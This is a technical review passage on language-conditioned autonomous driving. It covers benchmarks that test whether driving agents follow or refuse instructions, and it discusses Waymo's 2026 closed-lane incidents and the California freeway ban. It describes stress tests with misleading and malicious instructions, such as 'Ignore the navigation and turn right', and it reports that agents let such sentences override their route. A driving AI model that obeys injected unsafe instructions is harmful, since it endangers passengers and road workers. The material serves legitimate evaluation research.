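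- A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" becomes "Just up ahead, take a left."
- An ambiguous variant leaves out a detail, as in "Make a turn up ahead."
- A noisy variant contains typing errors or odd capitals and punctuation.
- A misleading variant contradicts the route, as in "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

The table shows the average Driving Scores. Routes on the short track are under 150 metres, and those on the full track are over 500 metres.

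| Instruction text | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Ambiguous | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Noisy | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On the short track, misleading text roughly halved the scores of LMDrive and BEVDriver, mostly because cars left the route, at which point the benchmark ends the run. LMDrive's share of the route completed fell from 75% to 46% and BEVDriver's from 81% to 43%, while the part of the score that counts infractions changed much less.

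Leaving the route may have been the right response. In the published examples, the misleading sentence replaces the original one, so the agent never receives the correct direction. A car that safely turns right after being told "Ignore the navigation and turn right" fails the test even though it did what its passenger asked. The result shows that both agents will let a sentence override the planned route. Whether they should depends on who is speaking and whether the turn is safe, but the test doesn't vary either factor. The ambiguous variants have a similar problem, since "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't specify which way to go at a crossroads.

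The infraction score can also be misleading. With ambiguous text on the full track, BEVDriver's score improved from 0.82 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), while its route completion fell from 60% to 32%. Hamid and colleagues explain that a car that leaves the route early has less time to commit infractions, and recommend looking at route completion instead.

### Typing errors that raised the score

On the full track, LMDrive scored 9.4 points higher with typing errors in its instructions than with clean instructions. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the model is unstable when the wording changes. That may be true, but they report no repeated runs or error bars, so part of the gain could be chance.

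The original LMDrive tests suggest how much scores vary by chance. Shao and colleagues ran LMDrive three times on the full track with each of five pretrained language models and reported spreads of 1.5 to 3.8 points. If these are standard deviations, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times as large, or about 2 to 5 points. A gain of 9.4 points is more than chance would usually produce. But the table has eight comparisons for the full track alone, so one result of this size would not be very surprising if the true spread is near the upper end of that range.

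An unusually low baseline is an unlikely explanation, because 35.6 is close to the 34.0 and 36.2 that Shao and colleagues measured with their two best language models. The unusual score is the one with typing errors from Hamid and colleagues' own templates. When they had GPT-4o write the typing errors instead, LMDrive scored 30.6, 5.0 points below the baseline. The two sets of typing errors had the same meaning, but their scores were 14.5 points apart. The model may be very sensitive to individual letters, or a tiny difference in steering at the start of a long route may put the car in different traffic a minute later. Running the original instructions eight times would help to distinguish these explanations.

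Until someone does that, LMDrive's loss of 4.4 points from misleading text on the full track is weak evidence, since harmless typing errors changed its score by more than twice as much. The losses of more than 30 points on the short track are far too large to be due to chance, but their size depends on the source of the text. BEVDriver lost 12.8 points instead of 32.5 when GPT-4o wrote the misleading text.

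### Testing obedience and refusal together

Xie and colleagues built separate benchmarks for refusal and obedience and ran the same models on both, because an agent can pass the first by ignoring every instruction and the second by following every one.

CARLA-F tests whether an agent follows instructions. Its 210 routes have no other traffic and every light is green, so the car can safely carry out every instruction. Each route starts with a speed instruction, followed by a series of manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. In the main version, the agent gets no other route information. Several routes can start from the same spot with different instructions, so an agent that always takes the road that looks most likely will fail some of them. A lane change counts as successful if the car is in the correct lane for most of the last fifth of that stretch. A turn counts if the car ends up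 within 15 metres of the correct place. After one failure, all remaining manoeuvres on the route count as failed.

B2D-C tests whether a driving agent refuses unsafe instructions. It uses 30 kinds of situation from Bench2Drive, with five routes each, and sends an unsafe instruction at the moment the danger appears. For instance, when a pedestrian steps into the road, the instruction may be to speed up, and when an accident blocks the lane, it may be to stay in that lane. Many of these instructions would be harmless on an empty road, so the agent has to judge them by the scene.

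The main comparison is with SimLingo, an earlier vision-language-action model. Each instruction to SimLingo can come with a tag that prioritizes either obedience or safety. The table also includes two reduced versions of SafeDriveVLA. All models received their directions as sentences.

| Model | Safe instructions followed (CARLA-F) | Speed error (CARLA-F) | Driving Score (B2D-C) | Collisions (B2D-C) | Traffic violations (B2D-C) |
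|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 1.4 m/s | 72.8 | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, obedience first | 55.6% | 1.3 m/s | 56.3 | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, safety first | 55.6% | 1.7 m/s | 72.8 | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA, base model only | 55.1% | 2.6 m/s | 79.2 | 46 | 47 |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes | 59.8% | 4.1 m/s | 87.3 | 40 | 10 |
| SafeDriveVLA, complete | 83.0% | 4.3 m/s | 85.9 | 38 | 9 |

When told to put obedience first, SimLingo followed only 3 percentage points more of the safe instructions but had 100 more collisions on the 150 unsafe routes. Telling it to put safety first hardly changed its behaviour on those routes, so it seems to have had little ability to recognise the danger.

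SimLingo's lane changes show why this test has to be closed-loop. Its developers had reported an 83% success rate for lane changes in an open-loop test, but in CARLA-F it completed none. The other models' percentages imply that the benchmark has 62 lane changes, 33 left and 29 right, of which the complete SafeDriveVLA finished 42. Some of SimLingo's lane changes will have counted as failures only because of an earlier mistake on the route, but it got more than 80% of its turns right, so it probably reached many of the lane changes. A likely reason for the gap is that the open-loop test requires only one plan that heads for the next lane, while in closed-loop driving the model keeps making new plans as it crosses, and any of them may steer back.

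Fixed commands are still easier to follow than sentences. ORION, a model that accepts only commands, followed 88% of them in CARLA-F, a higher share than SafeDriveVLA did with either commands or sentences.

### What the unsafe routes leave open

Collisions fell from 60 with SimLingo to 38 with SafeDriveVLA, mostly because SafeDriveVLA uses a different base model. That model had 46 collisions without any of the new parts, so switching to it removed 14 of the 22 collisions, and the new parts removed the other 8. The new parts had a far larger effect on traffic violations, which they cut from 47 to 9.

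B2D-C may also reward agents for following speed instructions poorly. In more than half of its 30 situations, at least one of the unsafe instructions sets a speed, such as 10 m/s. An agent that is bad at following speed instructions will be safer there even if it never refuses one. The complete SafeDriveVLA missed the requested speed in CARLA-F by 4.3 m/s on average, or about 15 km/h, three times SimLingo's error. The 83% for safe instructions doesn't reflect this, because Xie and colleagues left speed out of that average. The benchmarks therefore don't fully distinguish models that refuse unsafe speed instructions from models that fail to follow speed instructions in general.

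A model could also use the wording as a shortcut. Many of the unsafe sentences contain "ignoring other factors" or "without stopping", phrases that a passenger would seldom add to an ordinary request. A model that became cautious whenever these phrases appeared could do well without using any information about the road. Using identical sentences in both benchmarks would prevent this. For example, the agent might receive "turn left at the junction" once with an empty road and once with a lorry approaching.

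A safe refusal can still lower a vehicle's Driving Score. In one example, SafeDriveVLA is told to turn left at 8 m/s, begins to obey, and then goes straight because the turn would have hit another car. It avoids the collision but loses points for leaving its route. Sometimes refusing is not enough. If a building site blocks the lane and the instruction is to stay in it, a car that stops is safe, but it must drive around the obstacle to finish the route. Exploratory results in *Language2Drive* (2026) suggest that avoiding a forbidden action and completing a useful replacement are distinct abilities, and the paper recommends scoring them separately. In B2D-C, the collision count comes close to measuring avoidance, while the success rate depends on both abilities. SafeDriveVLA succeeded on 67% of the routes and SimLingo on 37%.

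Xie and colleagues also tested malicious instructions on 15 routes, which lowered SimLingo's Driving Score from 95.7 to 76.0 and SafeDriveVLA's from 94.7 to 83.9.

### Strict, cautious and fallback modes

In SafeDriveVLA, the model has to output one of three labels for how to handle an instruction before it produces a path. "Strict" means carrying out the instruction now, "cautious" means following it while giving way to hazards, and "fallback" means overriding it.

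To train this step, Xie and colleagues labelled every moment in their recordings of an expert driving program, based on how the expert moved over the next 2.5 seconds. For a turn, they compared the distance the expert covered with the furthest it could have gone in that time. The label was strict if the expert covered at least 70% of that distance, fallback if it covered less than 10%, and cautious if it fell in between. For a lane change, the label depended on how soon the car moved 0.3 metres sideways. On 600 new frames, the model chose the same label as these rules 90% of the time. It did worst on left turns, at 77%, because the right label there can depend on small differences in the oncoming traffic.

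The rules label each frame by what the expert did, not why. A car waiting at a red light before a left turn is labelled "fallback", although it will follow the command when the light changes. In a sample of 3,225 training frames, 44% had this label, as did 78% of the sampled frames with a command to change lane to the right. An expert that follows its own planned route has little reason to reject a command permanently, so most of these frames probably show waiting. The model therefore gets plenty of practice at recognising commands it can't follow yet, but probably much less at recognising commands it will never be able to follow.

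### Predicting what obeying would lead to

The model also receives a prediction of what would happen if the car obeyed the instruction immediately. A program matches the instruction to one of six commands and looks up a standard path for that command, which in most cases is an average of 20,000 recorded paths. A second network, called a world model, then predicts how the scene would develop if the car followed this path for 2.5 seconds, and outputs the prediction as a compact set of numbers rather than a picture. Most earlier driving models with this kind of prediction used the path that the expert took or that the model itself was planning, so the prediction couldn't reveal the danger in an instruction that neither the expert nor the model followed.

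Xie and colleagues tested the world model's predictions on 5,095 clips that began without a hazard. They trained a small detector to recognise hazards from the numbers that describe a scene, and measured how often it rated a scene with a hazard as more dangerous than one without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For a point two seconds ahead, the detector scored 0.65 from the starting scene alone, 0.74 with the prediction, and 0.79 with the real future scene. The predictions therefore contain information about the future, but would make a weak alarm on their own. The world model was given the path the car really took, so the result doesn't show how good its predictions are for an instruction that the car should refuse.

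Without these predictions, the version with modes was almost as reluctant to follow safe instructions as the base model. Adding the predictions raised the share of safe instructions it followed from 60% to 83%, and lowered its Driving Score on the unsafe routes by only 1.4 points. Xie and colleagues explain that the version with modes was too cautious because it couldn't foresee the result of obeying, and that the predictions let the complete model recognise when obeying is safe.

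Xie and colleagues don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the prediction may help just by giving the model a very clear signal to change lanes. The gain appeared in CARLA-F, where there is no traffic and hence almost no danger to foresee. The standard path for a lane change is also abrupt. The average of the recorded paths hardly moved sideways, so they replaced it with one that shifts a full lane width in the first half second. When they replaced the standard path with a continuation of the car's recent motion, performance fell on all three of their closed-loop benchmarks, but this removed both the foresight and the signal to change lanes. Giving the model the standard path without any prediction would show whether the foresight or the signal matters.

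More training data alone did not solve the problem. With five times as much data, the base model's Driving Score on the unsafe routes rose from 70.6 to 79.2, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65% to 55%.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The labels may not match what the expert intended, and the benchmarks draw their sentences from fixed lists. The standard paths contain no speeds, which contributes to the model's large speed error. The predictions can be wrong, don't explicitly model how other drivers would respond to the car, and don't guarantee safety.

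### Why wrong commands hurt some models and not others

Xie and colleagues made NavSim-C to test models on real camera images. They chose 300 scenes from NAVSIM and replaced the command in each with one to turn left or right that would make the car hit something, leave the drivable area or cross into oncoming traffic. NAVSIM uses the same command for turns and lane changes, so they kept only scenes where both would be unsafe. They tested four existing models but not SafeDriveVLA, which had been trained only on simulated images from a single camera.

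| Model | PDMS, original commands | PDMS, unsafe commands | On drivable area, original | On drivable area, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 88.2 | 70.7 | 94.9% | 79.0% |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 76.9 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| ReCogDrive | 90.5 | 81.7 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| CuriousVLA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 97.2% | 93.0% |

The results reported by Xie and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models follow commands blindly. A model that always obeyed would have ended almost every scene in a collision or outside its proper lane. AutoVLA, the worst of the four, left the drivable area in 63 of the 300 scenes and caused a collision in about 38 at most. It was too ready to obey, but it avoided both outcomes in roughly two-thirds of the scenes.

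The size of the drops is also uncertain, because the two columns for each measure can't come from the same 300 scenes. A car either stays on the drivable area or doesn't, so each scene is worth a third of a percentage point, and 300 scenes can't produce a score of 94.9%. The original scores probably come from a larger set. If the 300 scenes are harder than average, the models would have scored lower on them even with the right commands, and part of AutoVLA's fall from 88.2 to 70.7 would be due to the scenes rather than the commands.

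Even with that caveat, the result seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' experiment, in which Transfuser's PDMS stayed at about 84 after they changed its commands. Much of the discrepancy comes from differences between the models. Wu and colleagues show Transfuser staying on the original road when commanded to turn right, and an unsafe command doesn't make driving less safe if the model ignores it. Hua and colleagues probably also retrained Transfuser with the altered commands, which would have taught it not to rely on them.

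The choice of scenes also affects the scores. Hua and colleagues averaged over all 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes. In most of them, a wrong command is unlikely to do damage because the road and the car's motion already show where to go, as Gao and colleagues found for turns. Xie and colleagues picked scenes in which obeying the command would be dangerous. If a model lost 17.5 points on 300 such scenes and none elsewhere, its average over the full test would fall by only 0.4 points, which is no more than the chance differences between Hua and colleagues' altered versions of Transfuser. An average over ordinary scenes can therefore hide a serious weakness, but a score from hand-picked scenes doesn't measure how often that weakness would matter on a normal drive.

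### A safety check that trusts the route

SafeDriveVLA has to learn when to overrule its directions, whereas *AutoAgent0* (2026) puts most of its safety rules outside the driving model. Its supervising program checks each path the driving model proposes against the detected surroundings and a map. It rejects paths that would soon hit something or end off the road, and scores the rest with a formula adapted from PDMS. A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. On Fail2Drive, this raised the success rate of one driving model, SparseDriveV2, from 63% to 83%.

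The program also compares each path with the route instruction. It measures the direction from the car to the end of the path, treating less than 10 degrees as straight on and more than 15 as a turn. A path that matches the instruction gets a weight of 1, an ambiguous one 0.5, and one that contradicts it 0. This stops the car from choosing an easy road that leads away from its destination, but it also counts against the safe alternative when the route is wrong.

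Suppose the instruction is "turn left" at a T-junction where the only road goes right, as in Carton and colleagues' wrong-command benchmark. The program rejects every path to the left because the map shows no road there. The path to the right is safe and can score 7/12, or 0.58, which is enough to pass even though it makes no progress along the false route. But its direction weight is zero. The car will turn right, as a sensible driver would, if a zero weight only ranks a path last, but it will have no path left if a zero weight rules a path out.

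In that case, a language model uses the camera images to choose from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle. But its prompt contains the same route instruction, and each new path has to pass the same checks. If none passes, the car brakes. Carton and colleagues would count that as safe if the car stopped before the junction, though it might then stay there. The language model also responds slowly, with median times of 4 to 9 seconds, and the CARLA simulation pauses while the program waits. On a real road, the car would have to slow down while it waited.

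A false instruction that the car can follow is less of a problem. If the position estimate is wrong and the command comes one junction early, *AutoAgent0*'s program would check the turn for obstacles and take it, leaving the car safe but on the wrong street. A stale map is more worrying, because the map check would still accept a path into a street that no longer exists, and the car would depend entirely on its sensors' detectors to detect the barrier. The gains on Fail2Drive don't show how the program would handle these cases, since the route instructions there lead to the right destination. Running it through the 60 cases of the wrong-command benchmark would show whether it takes the remaining road or stops.

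## Closed and altered roads that the map does not show

A road crew can close a lane faster than a mapping team can update a map. Even with an exact position and a route that matches the map, a vehicle can then drive into the closed lane unless someone tells it about the closure or it detects the closure in time. In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, and California barred them from its freeways.

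### How a closure reaches a vehicle

If a highway agency announces roadworks in advance, the operator can mark them on the map before the cars set out. Waymo used map updates, along with tighter weather limits, as a stopgap after its cars had trouble with flooded roads, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. But a map update only helps with known hazards, and a road crew may start early or close a different lane from the one planned.

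Live data is faster than map updates. American road agencies can publish roadworks in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, and navigation companies add drivers' reports and the speed of phones moving along the road. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving cars. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone directly. Cars must stay out of the zone, or leave if they are already inside. Because the zone is an area on a map, a car can obey the order only if it has a connection and can work out its own position.

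Waymo has said that a car that detects a changed road can plan another route and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. If the first car to reach a closure drives between the cones without recognising them, it can't warn the others. A false report can also keep the whole fleet off an open road.

When the map is wrong, the vehicle has to rely on the cones, signs and police officers at the scene. Cones can be difficult for software to interpret because they may be far apart. Where the speed limit is 65 mph (about 105 km/h), the federal manual on road signs and markings allows gaps of up to about 40 metres between cones alongside a closed lane, though states can require smaller ones. A human driver sees the row as a continuous barrier, but software that treats each cone as a separate small object will find plenty of free space between them.

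Speed makes late detection worse. If the car needs one second to react and then brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², its stopping distance is

distance = v × 1 s + v² / (2 × 3 m/s²)

A car needs about 43 metres to stop comfortably at 30 mph and about 170 metres at 65 mph. If it recognises a closed lane from 100 metres away, it can stop comfortably in a city but not on a freeway.

### From the first cone to a new route

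Detecting cones is only the start. The vehicle has to work out which lane they close and how far to trust them over the map. A developer can treat this as a question of probability. Suppose one lane in 1,000 on the car's routes is closed without the map showing it. Suppose also that the detector recognises 95% of closures, but reports a closure on 1% of open lanes, perhaps because a crew has left cones on the verge. The probability that a reported closure is real is then

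0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 8.7%

If a live feed has reported roadworks on that stretch, making the probability of a closed lane 50% before the car gets there, the same detection raises it to 99%. Live data is therefore useful even to a car with good sensors. A real car sees the cones in many images as it approaches, which also raises the probability, but by less than the same number of independent images would, because successive images tend to contain the same errors.

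Next, the planner has to decide whether to abandon the planned lane, or to stay out of a closed one that looks like a convenient way past a hazard. In simple form, it enters the lane if

p × C(closed) < C(other)

where p is the probability that the lane is closed, C(closed) the cost the software assigns to entering a closed lane, and C(other) the cost of the best alternative. Let C(closed) be 100 and let the alternative, braking hard behind a slow lorry, cost 20. With p at 8.7% the car enters the lane, and with p at 99% it stays out. But if the programmers have set C(closed) at only 10, the car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed. An onlooker can't tell these two mistakes apart, because in both cases the car drives between the cones.

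A car can also detect a hazard but respond too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop.

Once the software has rejected the planned lane, it must find a legal way round. It can remove the blocked road from its road network and search again from the car's current position. The new route may be only one block longer in a city grid, but on a freeway the car can't turn round and the next exit may be kilometres away. If one lane is closed, the car can merge into the next and keep its route, unless every lane is closed, in which case it has to follow a signed diversion or stop, perhaps with help from a remote operator. The software must also allow for closures that suspend ordinary rules, such as when a police officer waves traffic across a solid line.

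The vehicle must then remember what it has detected. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car may then have treated the instruction as over. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. The same problem can arise when a lorry hides part of a row of cones.

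### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo opened its driverless freeway service to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, the first such service in the United States according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). It later added Miami and Austin.

The first known cases of cars entering closures came five months later. Waymo described them in a filing with the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a work zone that the road authorities had planned in advance. On 19 April this happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to its operations, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

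On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes and entered construction zones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a ride in May in which a car carrying a couple accelerated to dangerous speeds through a work zone while police chased it. None of the 13 entries into work zones in April and May caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all with its fifth-generation driving system.

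Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise freeway work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. In the inequality above, the first change raises p for real closures and the second raises C(closed). Slowing down makes sense when p is middling, because it gives the car more time to find out whether the road is closed. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a closure.

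Waymo states in its filing that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. Waymo may have restored the service in stages.

After the June recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have started a rapid investigation after the first entry on 11 April. In his view, this was the third time that a quick fix had led to further incidents and then a recall. The first two involved cars driving into flooded areas and past stopped school buses. Waymo did respond to the early cases by limiting freeway driving in April, but this didn't prevent the seven entries in May, which supports his complaint about quick fixes.

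### The California ban

Waymo's vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The company's November recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Entries into closures | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Freeway limits, then changes to operations |
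| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway limits, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Nationwide freeway halt after California's order |

The last three entries probably led to the ban. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back all the traffic behind it. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder, and footage shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

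Accounts of the dates differ. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts the Burlingame entries on 5 November and the traffic break the next day. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places both in the previous week, which fits the three entries on 9 November in the recall documents. Like Potter, Rivers puts the Burlingame entries a day before the traffic break. If the recall date is right, the traffic break was on 10 November and the DMV acted a day later.

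The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, so the company can neither carry passengers nor test without a driver on any freeway in the state. It can still operate on other streets. The department found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. It noted that this happened despite earlier restrictions and the corrective measures that followed the entries of 18 May.

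To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, the roads and conditions the system is designed for. The DMV will review the corrections and can keep the restriction if it still finds problems. It has given no timetable and has not published how many closures a car must handle correctly. A tester needs about 3,000 independent closures without a single entry to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000.

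Waymo also halted freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV has authority only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had been running freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As of 30 November it had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways.

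### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also said that, by its own figures, its vehicles have overall had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers.

That record and the DMV's finding can both be right, because the closed-lane entries caused no crashes and so don't appear in crash statistics. The company had also offered freeway rides for only a year, so its earlier driverless miles with passengers were on other roads. A good average over all roads is therefore weak evidence about freeway work zones.

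The claim that the entries were "isolated" is harder to defend. At half a million trips a week, 11 entries in 40 days is roughly one per 260,000 trips, but most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. Entries per closure encountered would be a more useful rate, but Waymo's statements don't give the number of closures its cars met and avoided. The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 on three days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Near Burlingame, three cars entered one closure, so either no warning reached the second and third in time or they failed to act on it.

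### What went wrong in the closed lanes

Waymo's first recall filing describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". An ordinary map doesn't show a lane that a crew has closed for one night, but the filing does not attribute the entries into construction zones to Waymo's map. The form's field for the cause is blank.

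In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned closures, which suggests that this information either hadn't reached the cars or hadn't affected their routes. A correct map update or live feed might have prevented all six entries, even if the cars still didn't recognise the signs.

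The seven Bay Area entries are different, because some of those cars may have recognised the closure and entered it anyway to avoid something else. The wording "and/or" makes it unclear how many cars made each mistake. A better map could help when a car fails to recognise cones, but not when its planner rates a closed lane as less dangerous than the alternative.

For the November recall, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". He attributes it to the DMV, but links it to the federal recall report. He also quotes that the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". This wording suggests that Waymo was trying to keep cars away from known closures, and perhaps had not improved their ability to recognise cones. If so, a closure missing from the company's data would have remained a problem. Three days after the update,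 three cars entered lanes that a crew had marked with cones.

The attempt to pass the traffic break needs another explanation, because a rolling roadblock moves and no map could show it. The lanes ahead of the patrol cars may be empty and open. The car has to recognise that police vehicles moving slowly across the lanes mean it must stay behind them. Waymo's June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but that condition may not have applied on Interstate 280.

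### Tests with damaged maps

Real road changes are rare in recorded data, so researchers usually add errors to a correct map. They delete lane lines, shift them sideways or add lines that don't exist, and then measure how much worse the model performs.

*NavMapFusion* (2025) tests a model that draws a detailed map of the car's surroundings from sensor data, starting from a coarse navigation map. With more than 70% of the navigation map's lines deleted, the model did worse than with no navigation map at all. Training with missing lines helped, much as sensor dropout can help with missing camera images. A model trained only on complete maps may learn that there is no road wherever the map has no line. A mostly empty map would then mislead it, while a model without a map relies only on its sensors.

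Deleting lines from the map imitates a new road that the map doesn't show yet. With a closure, the map shows a lane that the car may not use. A tester can imitate that by adding a false lane to the map, but a real coned-off lane still has its tarmac and painted lines where the map shows them. A program that compares the map's lines with those in the camera image will find no difference there, and only the cones and signs reveal the closure.

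A road crew may use temporary paint to move all the lanes two metres to the left, while the old lines remain faintly visible. A car that follows its map will drive partly in the next lane. It may also calculate the wrong position, because its localisation software matches the new lines to the old map. To test this, the tester should shift only the lanes and leave the surrounding buildings where they are, because moving the whole map imitates a position error rather than roadworks.

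Testers can avoid these guesses by giving the model a real outdated map and sensor data recorded after the road changed. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, collected such cases from a self-driving fleet in North American cities. Because real changes were so infrequent, they trained their models mostly on artificial edits to the map, and found that the models could also detect real changes. The models only had to detect that the map and road disagreed. The test didn't measure what a vehicle would do next, so a model could detect every change and still leave the planner with the wrong route.

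### Blocked lanes in simulation

Closed-loop tests measure how a car responds to a blocked lane. Bench2Drive includes 45 routes on which an obstacle such as roadworks, an accident, a parked car or an opening door blocks all or part of the car's lane. On some routes, the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. In the benchmark's original results, UniAD completed 8 of the 45 routes without an infraction and VAD completed 11. SimLingo later succeeded on 57% of them, compared with 88% of the routes that call for emergency braking. Going round an obstacle is harder than emergency braking because the car must slow down or stop, find a gap in the traffic, change lanes and return.

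These are blocked lanes, though, and the route continues past the obstacle. A closed street requires a detour, which CARLA's usual limit on straying from the assigned route doesn't allow. Fail2Drive's route instructions also still lead to the destination.

CARLA's scoring also penalises a car that hits a cone or a worker, but not one that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Under those rules, Waymo's 24 entries, none of which caused a collision, could have counted as successful driving. A better test would prohibit entering the closed lane and give full credit for any legal route to the destination.

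Fail2Drive's pairing of altered and unaltered routes would suit such a test. The car would approach the same junction twice with the same map and route, once with the street open and once with it closed. An agent that always avoids the street would fail the first run, and one that always follows the route would fail the second. A third run could place stacked cones beside an open street to identify agents that treat any cone as a closure.

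### Would a simpler map be safer?

Some developers want to rely less on detailed maps. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, argued in 2019 that high-precision maps make a self-driving system brittle. If the car always reads the lanes from its cameras, nobody has to keep thousands of kilometres of lane lines up to date, and a repainted road needs no special handling. Every trip also exercises the car's ability to drive by what is actually there. *NavMapFusion* supports part of this argument, since it found that a badly incomplete map was worse than none.

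Developers who use detailed maps can reply that a map shows what the sensors can't see yet, such as the lanes beyond a bend or the exit behind a lorry. This is a considerable advantage at 65 mph, where stopping comfortably takes 170 metres. A map can also help the car detect that the road has changed. If the map shows three lanes and the car detects two lanes and a row of cones, the mismatch is a reason to slow down. A car without a map can't make this comparison. The *NavMapFusion* result is also consistent with this argument, because the harm came from a map with most of its lines missing, and training reduced the harm.

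Both kinds of car need a route. A car without a detailed lane-level map may still receive commands such as "turn left" from an ordinary navigation map, which can be just as out of date about a closed street. Removing the lane-level map removes one source of error, but it also leaves the car with little besides its sensors to check the command against.

The Waymo case doesn't settle the dispute. The company's cars use very detailed maps, so the entries show that such maps are not enough. But the failures Waymo has described, in recognising closures and weighing them against other hazards, could occur in a car with any map or none. A car without a detailed map would also have had to recognise the cones near Burlingame.

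## Stopping, slowing and asking for help when position or connection is lost

Detecting a fault only helps if the vehicle then does something safer than carrying on. When the protection level rises above the alert limit, or the sensors contradict the route, the software can respond in several ways. Most of these responses end in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue its trip.

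| Response | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keep following the lane | Working cameras or lidar, visible lane edges | At forks, in unmarked junctions, in roadworks |
| Slow down | Brakes and a view of the road ahead | When fast traffic comes up from behind |
| Leave at the next safe place | A way to find a shoulder, lay-by or exit, and time to reach it | When it means changing lanes with weakened sensors |
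| Stop in the lane | Brakes and a few seconds of reliable steering | In tunnels, in junctions, just past a bend |
| Hand over to the driver | An alert person in the driver's seat | When the driver needs longer than the car can safely continue |
| Ask a remote helper | A working connection and a free helper | When the car has to wait for the answer in traffic |

### Tunnels and junctions

In a tunnel, following the lane is usually the best first response, because a car can stay between the painted lines without a satellite position until it reaches a fork.

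A slower car can stop sooner, but unless its cameras correct the drift, it leaves a tunnel with a less accurate position estimate. In the earlier example of a 2 km tunnel, halving the car's speed roughly doubled its sideways error at the exit.

Stopping exposes the car and its passengers to traffic from behind, and it won't restore a satellite signal lost in a tunnel. A rule to stop and wait for a position would leave the car there until somebody fetched it. If the tunnel has no mobile signal either, the car can't ask for help. Driving out slowly between the lane lines restores both signals. Stopping is better if the cameras have also failed or something blocks the road ahead.

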